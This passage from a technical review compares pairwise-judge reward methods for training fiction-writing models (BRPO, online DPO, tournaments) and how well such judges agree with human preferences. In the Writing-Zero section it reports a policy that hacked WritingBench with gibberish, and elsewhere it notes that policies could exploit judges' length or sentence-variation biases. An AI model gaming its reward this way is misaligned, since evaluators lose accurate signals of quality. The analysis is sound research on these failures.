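| B | 2 (win) | −5 | −3 | −0.91 |
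| C | −2 (loss) | 0 | −2 | −0.39 |
| D | −2 (loss) | 0 | −2 | −0.39 |

The system removes draft B's outline before the comparison, so the judge never saw it. The judge preferred B's verse to its opponent's, but training still lowers B's probability more than that of any other draft in the group. Without the penalty, A and B would each have an advantage of 1, and C and D would each have −1. The penalty therefore also weakens the push against C and D, the two losing verses.

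This makes the policy learn the format first. Once every draft in a group follows the rules, no penalties apply and the rewards depend only on the comparison. Wei and colleagues say the model eventually learns to tell which tasks need an outline, and they call this an "emergent meta-cognitive ability". "Emergent" seems too strong, since each task is labelled as long or short and the reward function subtracts 5 points for the wrong choice. The policy still has to infer the kind of task from the request alone, but the reward teaches it to do so quite directly.

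### References from outside the group

A reference drawn from the group can only be as good as the policy. In Writing-RL, Lei and colleagues use outside references so that the policy's texts can be compared with better ones. Before training, they collect texts for each writing task from the starting policy and four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A separate judge grades these texts one at a time, and the grades determine their order from weakest to strongest. The schedule therefore depends partly on single-text grading, which Lei and colleagues criticize as noisy.

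Training begins with the weakest reference for each task. A task moves to the next reference in the list after a win and otherwise keeps its current one. Each task therefore advances at its own pace, and the procedure needs no extra drafts to measure how difficult a task has become.

A task moves up after a single win and never moves back down. If the policy has a 20% chance of beating a reference on each attempt, it has about a 67% chance of winning at least once in five attempts. Some tasks will therefore move up because of a lucky draft or a mistaken verdict. Requiring two wins in a row would be slower but more reliable.

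Moving on too soon leaves the policy with a reference it can rarely beat. If each draft has a 5% chance of winning, all the drafts in a group of eight lose about 66% of the time, and GRPO then has no differences to learn from. When Lei and colleagues used the best available reference from the start, the model scored lower on their benchmark than it had before training. A reference that is too weak also gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every draft wins. The schedule is meant to keep each task between these extremes.

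Lei and colleagues always place the policy's draft second, which can help or hurt it depending on the judge's position bias. Because every draft for a task sits in the same position, order can't directly favour one of the policy's drafts over another. The bias mostly makes the reference harder or easier to beat. A bias towards the second draft would also move tasks on to harder references before the policy was ready for them.

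Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, make a more general case for fixed references. They generate several "anchor" texts for each prompt with a frozen model and reward a draft according to how many anchors it beats. They argue that drawing anchors from the current policy ties the standard to a model that keeps changing. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, reject fixed references because the policy outgrows them. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how far the policy moves during training. A policy that always beats all its anchors stops learning, but a short run may end before that happens. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which covered chat and reasoning rather than fiction, anchors did about as well as comparisons within the group, or slightly better.

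### Online DPO

Raychev and colleagues avoid converting verdicts into rewards at all. They use online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the policy writes two drafts for each prompt, the judge picks a winner, and the loss function works directly on the pair. Writing *y*⁺ for the winner and *y*⁻ for the loser, the loss for a prompt *x* is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

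Here π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen model, normally the policy as it was before training. Each fraction is a draft's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen model. The bracket, or margin, is positive if the policy has shifted towards the winner more than towards the loser. Training lowers the loss by increasing the margin, which raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. "Online" means that the pairs are always fresh drafts from the current policy, whereas ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs.

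The constant β controls how soon the updates from a pair fade as its margin grows. The strength of each update is proportional to β times σ(−β × margin). The σ factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero. Raychev and colleagues normally set β to 0.02, which gives a factor of 0.27 at a margin of 50. With β at 0.1, the factor would be 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further effect. The margin is summed over whole stories, so for 1,500-token drafts a margin of 50 amounts to a shift of only about 3% per token. A small β lets the policy move further from where it started, much as a weak KL penalty does in GRPO.

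DPO and GRPO have different formulas but learn from a pair of drafts in similar ways. When a GRPO group has two drafts, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0, normalization gives them advantages of 1 and −1. GRPO then makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, as DPO does. The two methods differ mainly in how they weight the pair and how they limit changes to the policy.

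Raychev and colleagues ask the judge to compare each pair of drafts in both orders and discard the pair if the two verdicts conflict. Suppose the judge picks the better draft 60% of the time and the two verdicts are independent. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. The trainer discards the other 48% of pairs, and the remaining verdicts are right 69% of the time. A judge that always picks the first text gives conflicting verdicts on every pair, so the trainer discards them all. However, the program counts an answer it can't read as zero, so a pair with only one readable verdict still gets through without a check on order.

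A wrong verdict reverses the update. If the two drafts are nearly identical, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other almost cancel out, so the mistake has little effect. If the judge wrongly prefers an ornate story to a restrained one, the update pushes the policy towards ornament. Two judges with the same error rate could therefore train models that write quite differently. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of their results, although they haven't measured it.

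### Tournaments and rankings

BRPO gives every draft that beats the reference the same advantage, whether it is the best in the group or only slightly better than average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that this is too coarse, and they rank the whole group instead. They designed their method mainly for agents that plan trips or do research, but also used it to train a writing model.

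The most thorough way to rank a group of drafts is a round robin, which compares every draft with every other. A draft's share of wins estimates *w*, its chance of beating a random draft from the policy. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives the average of the advantages BRPO would have assigned with each of the other drafts as the reference. A round robin therefore estimates the same quantity as BRPO, but its result doesn't depend on which draft is randomly chosen as the reference.

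It also takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues chose a less demanding tournament, single elimination with seeding. The policy first writes one draft by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares each of the other drafts with this one to produce a rough ranking. The drafts then enter a knockout bracket, in which the strongest seed meets the weakest. A draft's final rank depends on the round in which it was eliminated, and average match scores separate drafts eliminated in the same round.

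Seeding matters because a knockout gives little information about how good the losers are. In an unseeded bracket of eight, the second-best draft has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it would finish no higher than fifth. In Zhang and colleagues' travel-planning runs, a model trained with seeded elimination did almost as well as one trained with a full round robin, while one trained with comparisons against a single anchor did worse. They report no such comparison for writing.

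The ranks then become rewards. With *N* drafts and ranks from 0 for the best to *N* − 1 for the worst, the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N - 1}$$

After the usual normalization, the best draft in a group of eight has an advantage of 1.53, the next has 1.09, and the worst has −1.53. These numbers are the same for every group, whether the drafts are almost equal or one is far better than the rest.

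Ranking can turn a judge's noise into large differences in advantage, which weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments for it. They point out that as the policy improves, a judge that scores single texts gives all the drafts similar scores, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO then divides by the small standard deviation and inflates differences that may be pure noise. But ranking spreads the advantages by a fixed amount, however close the drafts are. Eight equally good drafts still get advantages from 1.53 to −1.53, in an order determined by the judge's noise. Ranking helps only if the judge orders close drafts more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them, which is an empirical question.

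Wang and colleagues also offer a version of their method without anchors, in which a draft's reward is the number of other drafts in its group that it beats. They want larger quality gaps to produce larger reward gaps, but with a perfectly consistent judge, the win counts in a group of eight are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, so they show only the order of the drafts. Anchors reflect quality gaps better because two drafts of similar quality usually beat similar numbers of anchors.

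Wang and colleagues handle circular preferences by taking several votes on each pair. Suppose draft A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Their algorithm discards the narrowest result, C's win over A, and ranks the drafts A, B, C. This is reasonable if the circle comes from noise, but if it reflects readers' actual preferences, the ranking hides a disagreement that the judge had correctly detected.

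### How often the judge has to run

The methods differ greatly in how many judge calls they need. The table gives the count for 16 drafts, which for online DPO means two drafts for each of eight prompts.

| Method | Pairs | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| BRPO, one vote | 15 | 15 |
| BRPO, two votes | 15 | 30 |
| ACPO | 16 | 16 |
| Writing-RL | 16 | 16 |
| Online DPO, both orders | 8 | 16 |
| Seeded elimination, both orders | 30 | 60 |
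| Round robin, both orders | 120 | 240 |
| Eight fixed anchors, one order | 128 | 128 |

The methods that need the fewest judge calls all use about one per draft. Lei and colleagues put their judge's fees at roughly $54 for a full training run, which is a minor expense. The judge can become a major expense if it makes more comparisons or writes a long critique each time.

Discarding groups raises the number of judge calls needed for each usable group. With the perfectly consistent judge from the earlier example, BRPO's filter keeps 9 of 16 groups, so each usable group takes about 27 calls instead of 15, and the policy's drafts in the discarded groups go unused. Taking more votes per pair multiplies the number of calls. Wang and colleagues take eight votes per pair in their strongest setup, which with eight anchors would mean 1,024 calls for 16 drafts.

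Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but anchors do this only when there are few of them or many drafts. Comparing every pair in a group of eight drafts takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each draft with eight anchors takes 64. For a group of 16 drafts, using anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair only if there are seven or fewer anchors.

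The extra calls make each draft's advantage less noisy, but training also averages out noise over many groups. With the 240 calls of one round robin, BRPO could judge 16 groups, each from a different prompt, although the policy would have to write the additional drafts. No one has tested which is the better use of money for fiction.

### Which biases survive comparison

Wei and colleagues argue that comparisons depend less than single scores on the difficulty of the prompt and are less likely to reward long-winded text. These two problems are quite different under GRPO.

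GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any error that is the same for every draft of a prompt. A judge might score every draft of a difficult prompt two points too low, for example, or score romances too high when the prompt asks for one. GRPO also removes errors that multiply all of a group's rewards by the same factor. Raychev and colleagues found this when training their judge. They had doubled the reward for correct verdicts on pairs that the judge got right in both orders. Within a group, this turned rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 2, 2, 0 and 0. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 either way, so the bonus had practically no effect.

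The case for comparison therefore can't rest on errors that all the drafts in a group share, since GRPO with a scalar reward model already cancels them. What remains is bias that separates the drafts within a group, and here relative scoring does nothing by itself. Suppose the judge responds to a draft's quality *q* plus a bonus *b* for each unit of its length *L*. When it compares drafts *i* and *j*, its preference depends on

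$$(q_i - q_j) + b\,(L_i - L_j)$$

The length term disappears only if the drafts are equally long. If a scalar reward model has the same bias, subtracting the group mean in GRPO leaves the same term, with the group's average length in place of *L*_j.

For example, take four lighthouse stories and a judge that adds a point for every 300 words.

| Length in words | True quality | Quality as judged |
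|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 900 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,200 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,500 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

If the judge favors longer stories, the longest story beats all the others even when it is the worst, and the best story loses every match if it is the shortest. Reversing the order of the texts helps against position bias but not against this length bias, because a story is the same length in either position. A better tournament or more votes would only reproduce the wrong order more reliably, because they remove noise but not bias.

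A pairwise judge could still have a smaller *b* than a scalar model, because seeing two stories side by side might make it obvious that one is mostly padding. Only measurements of the judge or of the writing it produces can support this claim about what the judge detects.

Rewards of 1 and −1 limit how much a single exploit can gain. If a scalar model gives one padded draft in a group of 16 a very high score and the others equal scores, GRPO gives the padded draft an advantage of 3.87, while BRPO gives it at most 1. This protects the policy from sudden jumps, but a draft slightly longer than the reference can still win because of its length, so drafts can keep getting longer over many updates.

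The choice of reference affects how long a judge's bias toward length can keep making drafts longer. A fixed reference stays the same length, so once the policy's drafts are all long enough to win, they get equal rewards and the policy stops learning, including learning to write longer drafts. A reference from the group gets longer as the policy's drafts do, so a biased judge keeps rewarding drafts that are longer than the current average. ACPO's length penalty limits this growth for short pieces, but for long pieces it penalizes only drafts that are too short, so it doesn't limit their growth.

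## How often judges agree with recorded human preferences

The simplest way to check a judge, which requires no training run, is to measure how often it agrees with people. Researchers collect pairs of texts for which people have already chosen a winner and show them to the judge without the labels, ideally in both orders. The share of pairs for which the judge makes the same choice is its static accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

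A score also depends on luck, especially in a small test. For a judge with accuracy *p* on *n* pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the judge's true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1 point with 2,500 pairs, 2 points with 500, and 14 points with 11.

### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

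*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its stories, all written by people, from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories, averaging 550 words, and another 43,827 pairs are for training judges.

Vote counts are noisy, so the team dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They also dropped pairs whose vote counts were less than 25% apart. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. Longer stories still won 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. A judge that always picks the longer story now scores about 50%.

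The filters made a difference. A small scalar model trained on far more pairs, but without the timing rule, levelled off at 65%. With the timing rule and no length filter it reached 70%, and it strongly favoured the longer story in most pairs. (The test pairs went through the same filters as the training pairs, which may account for part of the benefit.)

Among judges with no extra training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%. GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 58% to 60%. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and used the most accurate one for each family of models. In three of the six, they told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so some of these judges may have been predicting votes rather than judging quality.

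Training on the 43,827 pairs raised accuracy to 78%, both for a scalar model and for a generative judge that outputs only the letter A or B. When the team trained the generative judge to reason first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72%. The drop is surprising because reasoning had helped Mahan and colleagues' judge on general instructions. GPT-4.1's explanations may be part of the cause, since GPT-4.1 itself picked the winner only 70% of the time. The reasoning judges also improved with size, up to 74%, while the letter-only judges did not, so the gap might close in larger models.

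### What a vote measures

An upvote shows that somebody liked a story enough to click, but the voter may not have read the other story in the pair or compared the two. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing, social dynamics and the author's reputation also attract votes.

To find the tastes behind the votes, they read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. They also fitted a simple model to features that a program had extracted from the stories, and it predicted 61% of the winners. Detailed inner thoughts and self-referential storytelling counted in a story's favour, while a sustained first-person perspective and long passages of world-building counted against it. These preferences concern the writing itself, but they reflect one forum's taste in short, punchy fiction.

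Fein and colleagues' scalar model only weakly predicted other readers' preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these two, they preferred the model's top pick 56.4% of the time, a small margin given that the model had ranked the two stories first and last out of 64.

The team also tried their best model on five public tests assembled by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The tests consist largely of edited drafts by language models, and experts supplied many of the labels. The model scored 67% on one test and between 47% and 54% on the other four. In reinforcement learning both drafts come from a language model, so these results may be a better guide than the 78% to the model's usefulness as a reward.

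### Pairs without obvious errors

A judge could do well on some tests just by spotting mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2025) tried to rule this out with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automated screen removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. The categories range from fantasy stories and poems to résumés and meeting minutes.

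Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. The agreement condition can only exclude pairs that someone scored as a tie, because if all three annotators pick a side, at least two must agree.

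Ying and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.7% for scalar reward models and 53.9% for untrained judges. They report 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before they decide, but that figure comes from one model in one language. They conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

| Generative reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
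| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

These six results average 64.6%, which is 12 points above the scalar models instead of 29. All three models write out their reasoning, so reasoning can't explain why one 7-billion-parameter model beats another by 25 points in English. Reasoning didn't help the untrained judges either. OpenAI's o3, which is built to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

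The results also show signs of errors. Two unrelated scalar models, one from Nvidia and one from Skywork, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and their averages also match each other. The text gives the best Chinese score of a generative model as 64.5%, but the results table gives 73.3%. The 81.8% result needs to be replicated before others build on it.

The pairs aren't closely matched for length, either. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so some very long winners account for much of the difference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and again describes them as length-matched.

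### Results by genre

Ying and colleagues stress how much each judge's accuracy varies by genre. The Nvidia model, for instance, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category contains only 11 pairs and that the Nvidia model got 2 of them right. A judge that guesses has about a 7% chance of getting at most 2 or at least 9 right, so if all 21 models in the study were guessing, one or two should still get scores this extreme.

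Some of the differences are too consistent to be luck. All 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, averaging about 38%, and above 50% on Chinese fiction, averaging about 66%. Their overall Chinese average was about 52%, which is close to what guessing would produce, even though their results in these two genres were far from chance. A score well below 50% means that a judge tends to pick the text the annotators rejected, so training on its verdicts would push a writing model away from what the annotators preferred.

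For English fiction, the same 14 judges averaged only 53% agreement, ranging from 41% to 71%. The English and Chinese datasets had different annotators and different stories, so the contrast with Chinese fiction may come from the judges, the annotators or the stories.

### Choosing one story out of four

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test of how well judges evaluate stories. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt and four stories, and the judge must pick the best one, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored highest among the existing judges, at 66.3%. It scored 73.3% on items where the winner stood out for fluency and about 63% where it stood out for coherence or creativity. The general-purpose scalar models scored between 15% and 50%, and several did worse than guessing.

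A score out of four looks lower than the same skill would in a pairwise test. Suppose the judge's odds of preferring the winner to any one of three equally good rivals are *k* to 1. If the Bradley–Terry formula extends to four stories, the judge picks the winner with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+3}$$

If a judge's odds of choosing the preferred response over each alternative were 9 to 1, it would be right 90% of the time on pairs and 75% of the time on sets of four. Assuming GPT-4o's odds are also the same against each alternative, its 66.3% on sets of four corresponds to about 86% on pairs.

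That seems very high compared with the other tests, and the way the items were labeled may help explain it. For 624 of the items, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models ranked them. When the rankings differed strongly, as they did for 230 items, people ranked the stories from scratch. For the other 394, people checked the combined ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. A judge whose preferences match those of other language models therefore has an advantage on these items.

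Xia and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and the better one reached 75.0% agreement. They describe its 100,000 training pairs as capturing real-world human preferences, but only about 6,000 were ranked by how many people read each story. In another 30,000, a language model deliberately made a human story worse, and in 10,000, only one of the two models had seen the human author's continuation. A language model chose the winner in most of the rest.

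A separate test provides more persuasive evidence for Xia and colleagues' model. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. This model and another reward model each chose the best of the 16, and this model's choice was the lower-ranked of the two in fewer than 30% of cases. As in reinforcement learning, the judge had to tell apart several drafts by the same writer.

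### Do judges favour machine-written style?

The other 509 items in StoryRMB each pair one human-written story with three written by language models, and the human story is always the right answer. Existing judges did much worse on these items. One common method, in which a language model scores each story separately, found the winner in 94% of the items with only machine-written stories and in 54% of those with a human winner. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to prefer machine-written stories.

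They are probably right, but the size of the gap is unreliable. Language models helped to label the first set, which should raise other language models' scores there. For the second set, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators only to confirm this, and dropped the 91 cases in which the annotators were unsure. People who start from the expected answer may confirm it too readily, which would make the judges look more biased than they are.

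To correct the bias, Xia and colleagues trained a reward model with human stories as winners and machine-written ones as losers, but it scored below 30% on their test, barely better than guessing. It had probably learned to recognize surface features of human prose rather than quality. They trained their final model without such direct contrasts, yet it still picks stories with more very short and very long sentences than the labelled winners have. They suspect it treats this variation, a trait of human writing, as a sign of quality, and a policy could exploit that by varying its sentence lengths without writing any better.

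A judge's general preference for machine-written prose has no direct effect when every draft comes from the same policy, but the judge would still tend to reward drafts that are closer to typical machine prose.

### The developers' own tests

Jia and colleagues tested the Writing-Zero judge on two private sets of mainly Chinese pairs, one with 1,036 samples of cultural and creative writing and the other with 831 samples of everyday writing, such as text messages and social media posts. The judge agreed with the recorded human preferences 57.5% of the time on the first set and 54.8% on the second. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised agreement to 59.2% and 57.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the examples used to start the judge's training, agreed less often, at 53.0% and 46.8%.

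Their scalar model did better still, with 64.7% and 62.8%, after training on about 20 times as many preference pairs as the judge. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra data, which is reasonable, but they didn't test this by training both on the same pairs. Accuracy on general tests is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on fiction, since two public scalar models scored 94% and 95% on RewardBench, a general test, but only 54% to 57% on the two writing tests.

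Li and colleagues tested their generative RLCS judge on the 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters. It scored 68.3%, compared with 54.1% for a scalar model built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. With 500 pairs, each score could easily be off by four points. The lead over the scalar model is too large to be chance, but the lead over Claude is less certain. The same judge scored 63.1% after supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning added about five points.

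The scalar model's accuracy was barely above chance after training, which is odd because trained scalar models did at least as well as generative judges on LitBench and in Jia and colleagues' tests. The model may have had too little data, since RLCS started from only about 4,000 labelled pairs.

Wei and colleagues report that AC-GenRM scores 80.7% on LitBench, the highest score on that test. They describe the figure as agreement with commercial judges, but their scores for those judges are identical to those Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the figure almost certainly measures agreement with votes too. AC-GenRM also trained on LitBench's training pairs, and without that training the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.8%. Training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter version from 48% to 73%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that small probably learned what these Reddit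 users vote for rather than how to judge fiction with subtlety.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The table gives the best score of each type of judge on each test, in per cent.

| Test | Source of the labels | Writers of the texts | Guessing | Untrained judge | Scalar model | Trained generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Reddit votes | People | 50 | 73 | 78 | 81 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | Language models | 50 | 69 | 63 | 82 |
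| StoryRMB | Language models and annotators | Language models and people | 25 | 66 | 75 | – |
| Writing-Zero, creative writing | Company's preference data | Not stated | 50 | 53 | 65 | 58 |
| RLCS | Screenwriters | Not stated | 50 | 62 | 54 | 68 |

RLCS's 68% and AC-GenRM's 81% can't be compared directly, because screenwriters and Reddit voters answered different questions about different texts. The tests also differ in difficulty. In WritingPreferenceBench, the winning English texts average 2.9 on the annotators' scale and the losing ones 1.6, so a typical pair contrasts a nearly publishable text with a predictable or formulaic one. Li and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differed in dialogue, pacing or plot. Both sets should be easier to judge than pairs of drafts written by the same policy for the same prompt.

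The ranking of the judges changes from test to test as well. Scalar models beat generative judges on Jia and colleagues' data and lose to them on Li and colleagues'. Fein and colleagues, who trained both types on the same pairs, found no real difference. Taken together, the results suggest that the amount and source of the training data matter more than the type of judge. (The untrained judges in these tests all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.)

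A model that predicts one kind of human judgment well does not reliably predict another. The model trained on Reddit votes scored close to chance on most of the tests of edited drafts. WQRM, a reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on edits of machine-written prose, scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, where chance is 25%.

### How disagreement between readers limits accuracy

No judge can match every label if readers disagree with each other. Suppose that each label comes from one reader, who sides with the majority of readers with probability *a*, and that the judge picks the majority's favourite with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, the judge's measured accuracy is

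$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

A perfect judge, with *p* equal to 1, scores *a*. If readers side with the majority 80% of the time, the highest possible score is 80%, and a judge that picks the majority's favourite 80% of the time scores only 68%. Two readers would also agree with each other just 68% of the time. At that level of disagreement, the RLCS judge's 68.3% would mean that it predicts one screenwriter's choice about as well as a second screenwriter would. If the screenwriters nearly always agreed, the same score would mean that the judge gets almost a third of the pairs wrong.

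Studies conflict on how much expert readers disagree about fiction. Fein and colleagues cite psychological research from 1982 in which experts agreed closely when they ranked creative prose and poetry. Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found low agreement between people evaluating creative writing. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training their annotators but don't report the figure, so we can't tell how close the 81.8% is to the highest score that disagreement between annotators allows.

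Reddit's labels combine many readers' votes, so one reader's odd taste matters less. The highest possible agreement on LitBench must be at least about 80%, because AC-GenRM has reached it. Each crowd worker's label, by contrast, recorded one person's choice. If each worker sided with the majority 65% of the time, a 56.4% match would mean that Fein and colleagues' model picked the majority's favourite for about 71% of the prompts.

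Filtering out disputed pairs raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach, but it also makes the test less like training, where many pairs of drafts are close in quality and readers would disagree about them. In their training experiments, Raychev and colleagues found that static accuracy was a misleading guide to which judge trains the better writing model.

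## Gains reported from training runs and scored by machine

A more direct way to test a judge is to train a writing model with it and see whether the writing improves. Evaluation usually involves hundreds of texts per model, so another language model usually scores them. A higher score may mean that the stories got better or that the writing model learned to produce text that language models score highly.

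### Writing-Zero and the unreadable winner

Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero from Qwen3-32B-Base and Writing-R1 from an in-house model already trained on example answers (the supervised model in the table). They trained both with BRPO, using the pairwise judge for rewards. For comparison, they also trained each starting model with GRPO, using the scalar reward model.

The team used two tests. WritingBench is a public set of more than 1,000 writing tasks, scored out of 10. The in-house test has 211 user requests, and a separate scalar reward model scores the responses on a scale with no fixed maximum.

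| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised model, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

On the in-house test, models trained with the pairwise judge scored higher than those trained with the scalar reward, by 1.01 points for Writing-Zero and 0.24 for Writing-R1. If the scorer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps mean that people should prefer the Writing-Zero text about 73% of the time and the Writing-R1 text about 56% of the time. On WritingBench, the models trained with the scalar reward scored higher in both comparisons. Writing-Zero also scored below the supervised model, which had no reinforcement learning for writing.

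The model with the highest WritingBench score, 8.87, produced largely unreadable gibberish. Jia and colleagues noticed its responses degenerating early in the training run, crossed out the score in their results, and concluded that a policy can hack WritingBench. According to Lei and colleagues, each task in the benchmark has its own five criteria, and a critic model scores the text against them. A critic that checks one criterion at a time could conceivably find signs of each in a text that makes no sense as a whole, but Jia and colleagues don't establish what caused the high score.

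The in-house scorer gave the same model 2.83, the lowest score of any trained model. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that their scorer resists such hacking, but 2.83 is still far above the base model's 1.23. The base model had never been trained to answer requests, so its writing may have been even worse. If it wasn't, the in-house scorer also rated gibberish too highly.

The tests also disagree about the supervised model trained with the scalar reward, which beats its pairwise counterpart on WritingBench but loses to it on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues report no collapse in this model, so gibberish doesn't explain the disagreement. Anyone who accepts the in-house result therefore has to distrust WritingBench even for models with no reported collapse.

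### What the Writing-Zero comparison leaves open

Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so their results don't isolate the effect of either. BRPO limits the reward one exploit can get, so the algorithm alone might have kept Writing-Zero readable. One missing experiment would train with GRPO on the pairwise judge's verdicts. Another would turn the scalar model's scores into wins and losses against a random reference draft, then train on those with BRPO. If the model from the second experiment also stayed readable, BRPO would deserve much of the credit.

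Jia and colleagues trained the in-house scorer on human preferences between earlier responses to the same 211 requests that make up the test. They report that it agrees closely with human evaluation, but they give no figure, and they measured the agreement on that same test set. A scorer that fits the preferences it was trained on can still score new kinds of text inaccurately, and reinforcement learning tends to produce new kinds of text. It isn't clear whether this favours the scalar reward model or the pairwise judge, since both were trained on the company's own preference data.

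Jia and colleagues also trained a version of Writing-Zero with two votes per comparison, which doubled the number of judge calls. It scored 8.35 on WritingBench and 3.86 on the in-house test, gains of 0.06 and 0.02. They present this as a sign that a more accurate reward trains a better writer, but differences this small could easily come from chance.

### Gains for smaller models

Wei and colleagues trained the UniCreative models with AC-GenRM, and Lei and colleagues trained the Writing-RL models with Qwen-Plus as the judge. Both papers report WritingBench scores out of 100, given by the benchmark's specially trained critic. Writing-RL also reports scores on Creative-Writing-Bench, the creative part of EQ-Bench, where a different language model scores the writing. Writing-RL's starting models had already been trained on WritingBench's training examples.

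| System | Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniCreative | Qwen3-1.7B | WritingBench | 63.06 | 73.65 | 10.59 |
| UniCreative | Qwen3-4B | WritingBench | 71.35 | 77.36 | 6.01 |
| UniCreative | Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | 77.11 | 82.42 | 5.31 |
| Writing-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench | 83.71 | 87.23 | 3.52 |
| Writing-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | Creative-Writing-Bench | 70.24 | 73.19 | 2.95 |
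| Writing-RL | Qwen2.5-14B | WritingBench | 84.95 | 88.27 | 3.32 |
| Writing-RL | Qwen2.5-14B | Creative-Writing-Bench | 79.27 | 83.17 | 3.90 |
| Writing-RL | Llama-3.1-8B | WritingBench | 83.75 | 87.11 | 3.36 |
| Writing-RL | Llama-3.1-8B | Creative-Writing-Bench | 77.70 | 82.67 | 4.97 |

These scores can't be compared across the two papers. Lei and colleagues report a WritingBench score of 83.42 for GPT-4o, while Wei and colleagues report 75.46. That eight-point gap is larger than most of the gains in the table. Most of WritingBench also isn't fiction. Literature and art is one of its six domains, alongside fields such as finance, law and education. But UniCreative's 8-billion-parameter model gained more in literature and art (7.12 points) than it did overall.

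Wei and colleagues report two scores for the 8-billion-parameter starting model, 75.56 and 77.11. They cautiously calculate the gain from the higher score, but the two scores differ by more than a quarter of that gain. Their reward also combined the judge's verdict with the outline and length penalties. Without a run that used only the verdict, or one that replaced it with a scalar score, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from pairwise judging.

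UniCreative's largest gains came on short Chinese greetings, where the share of excellent ratings for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. But AC-GenRM had trained on the same greetings dataset, so the judge rewarding the policy was unusually well fitted to that dataset's preferences. Wei and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to forced planning, which they say harms short pieces. Their results make this doubtful, because the same model scored only 43.6% with its thinking mode switched off.

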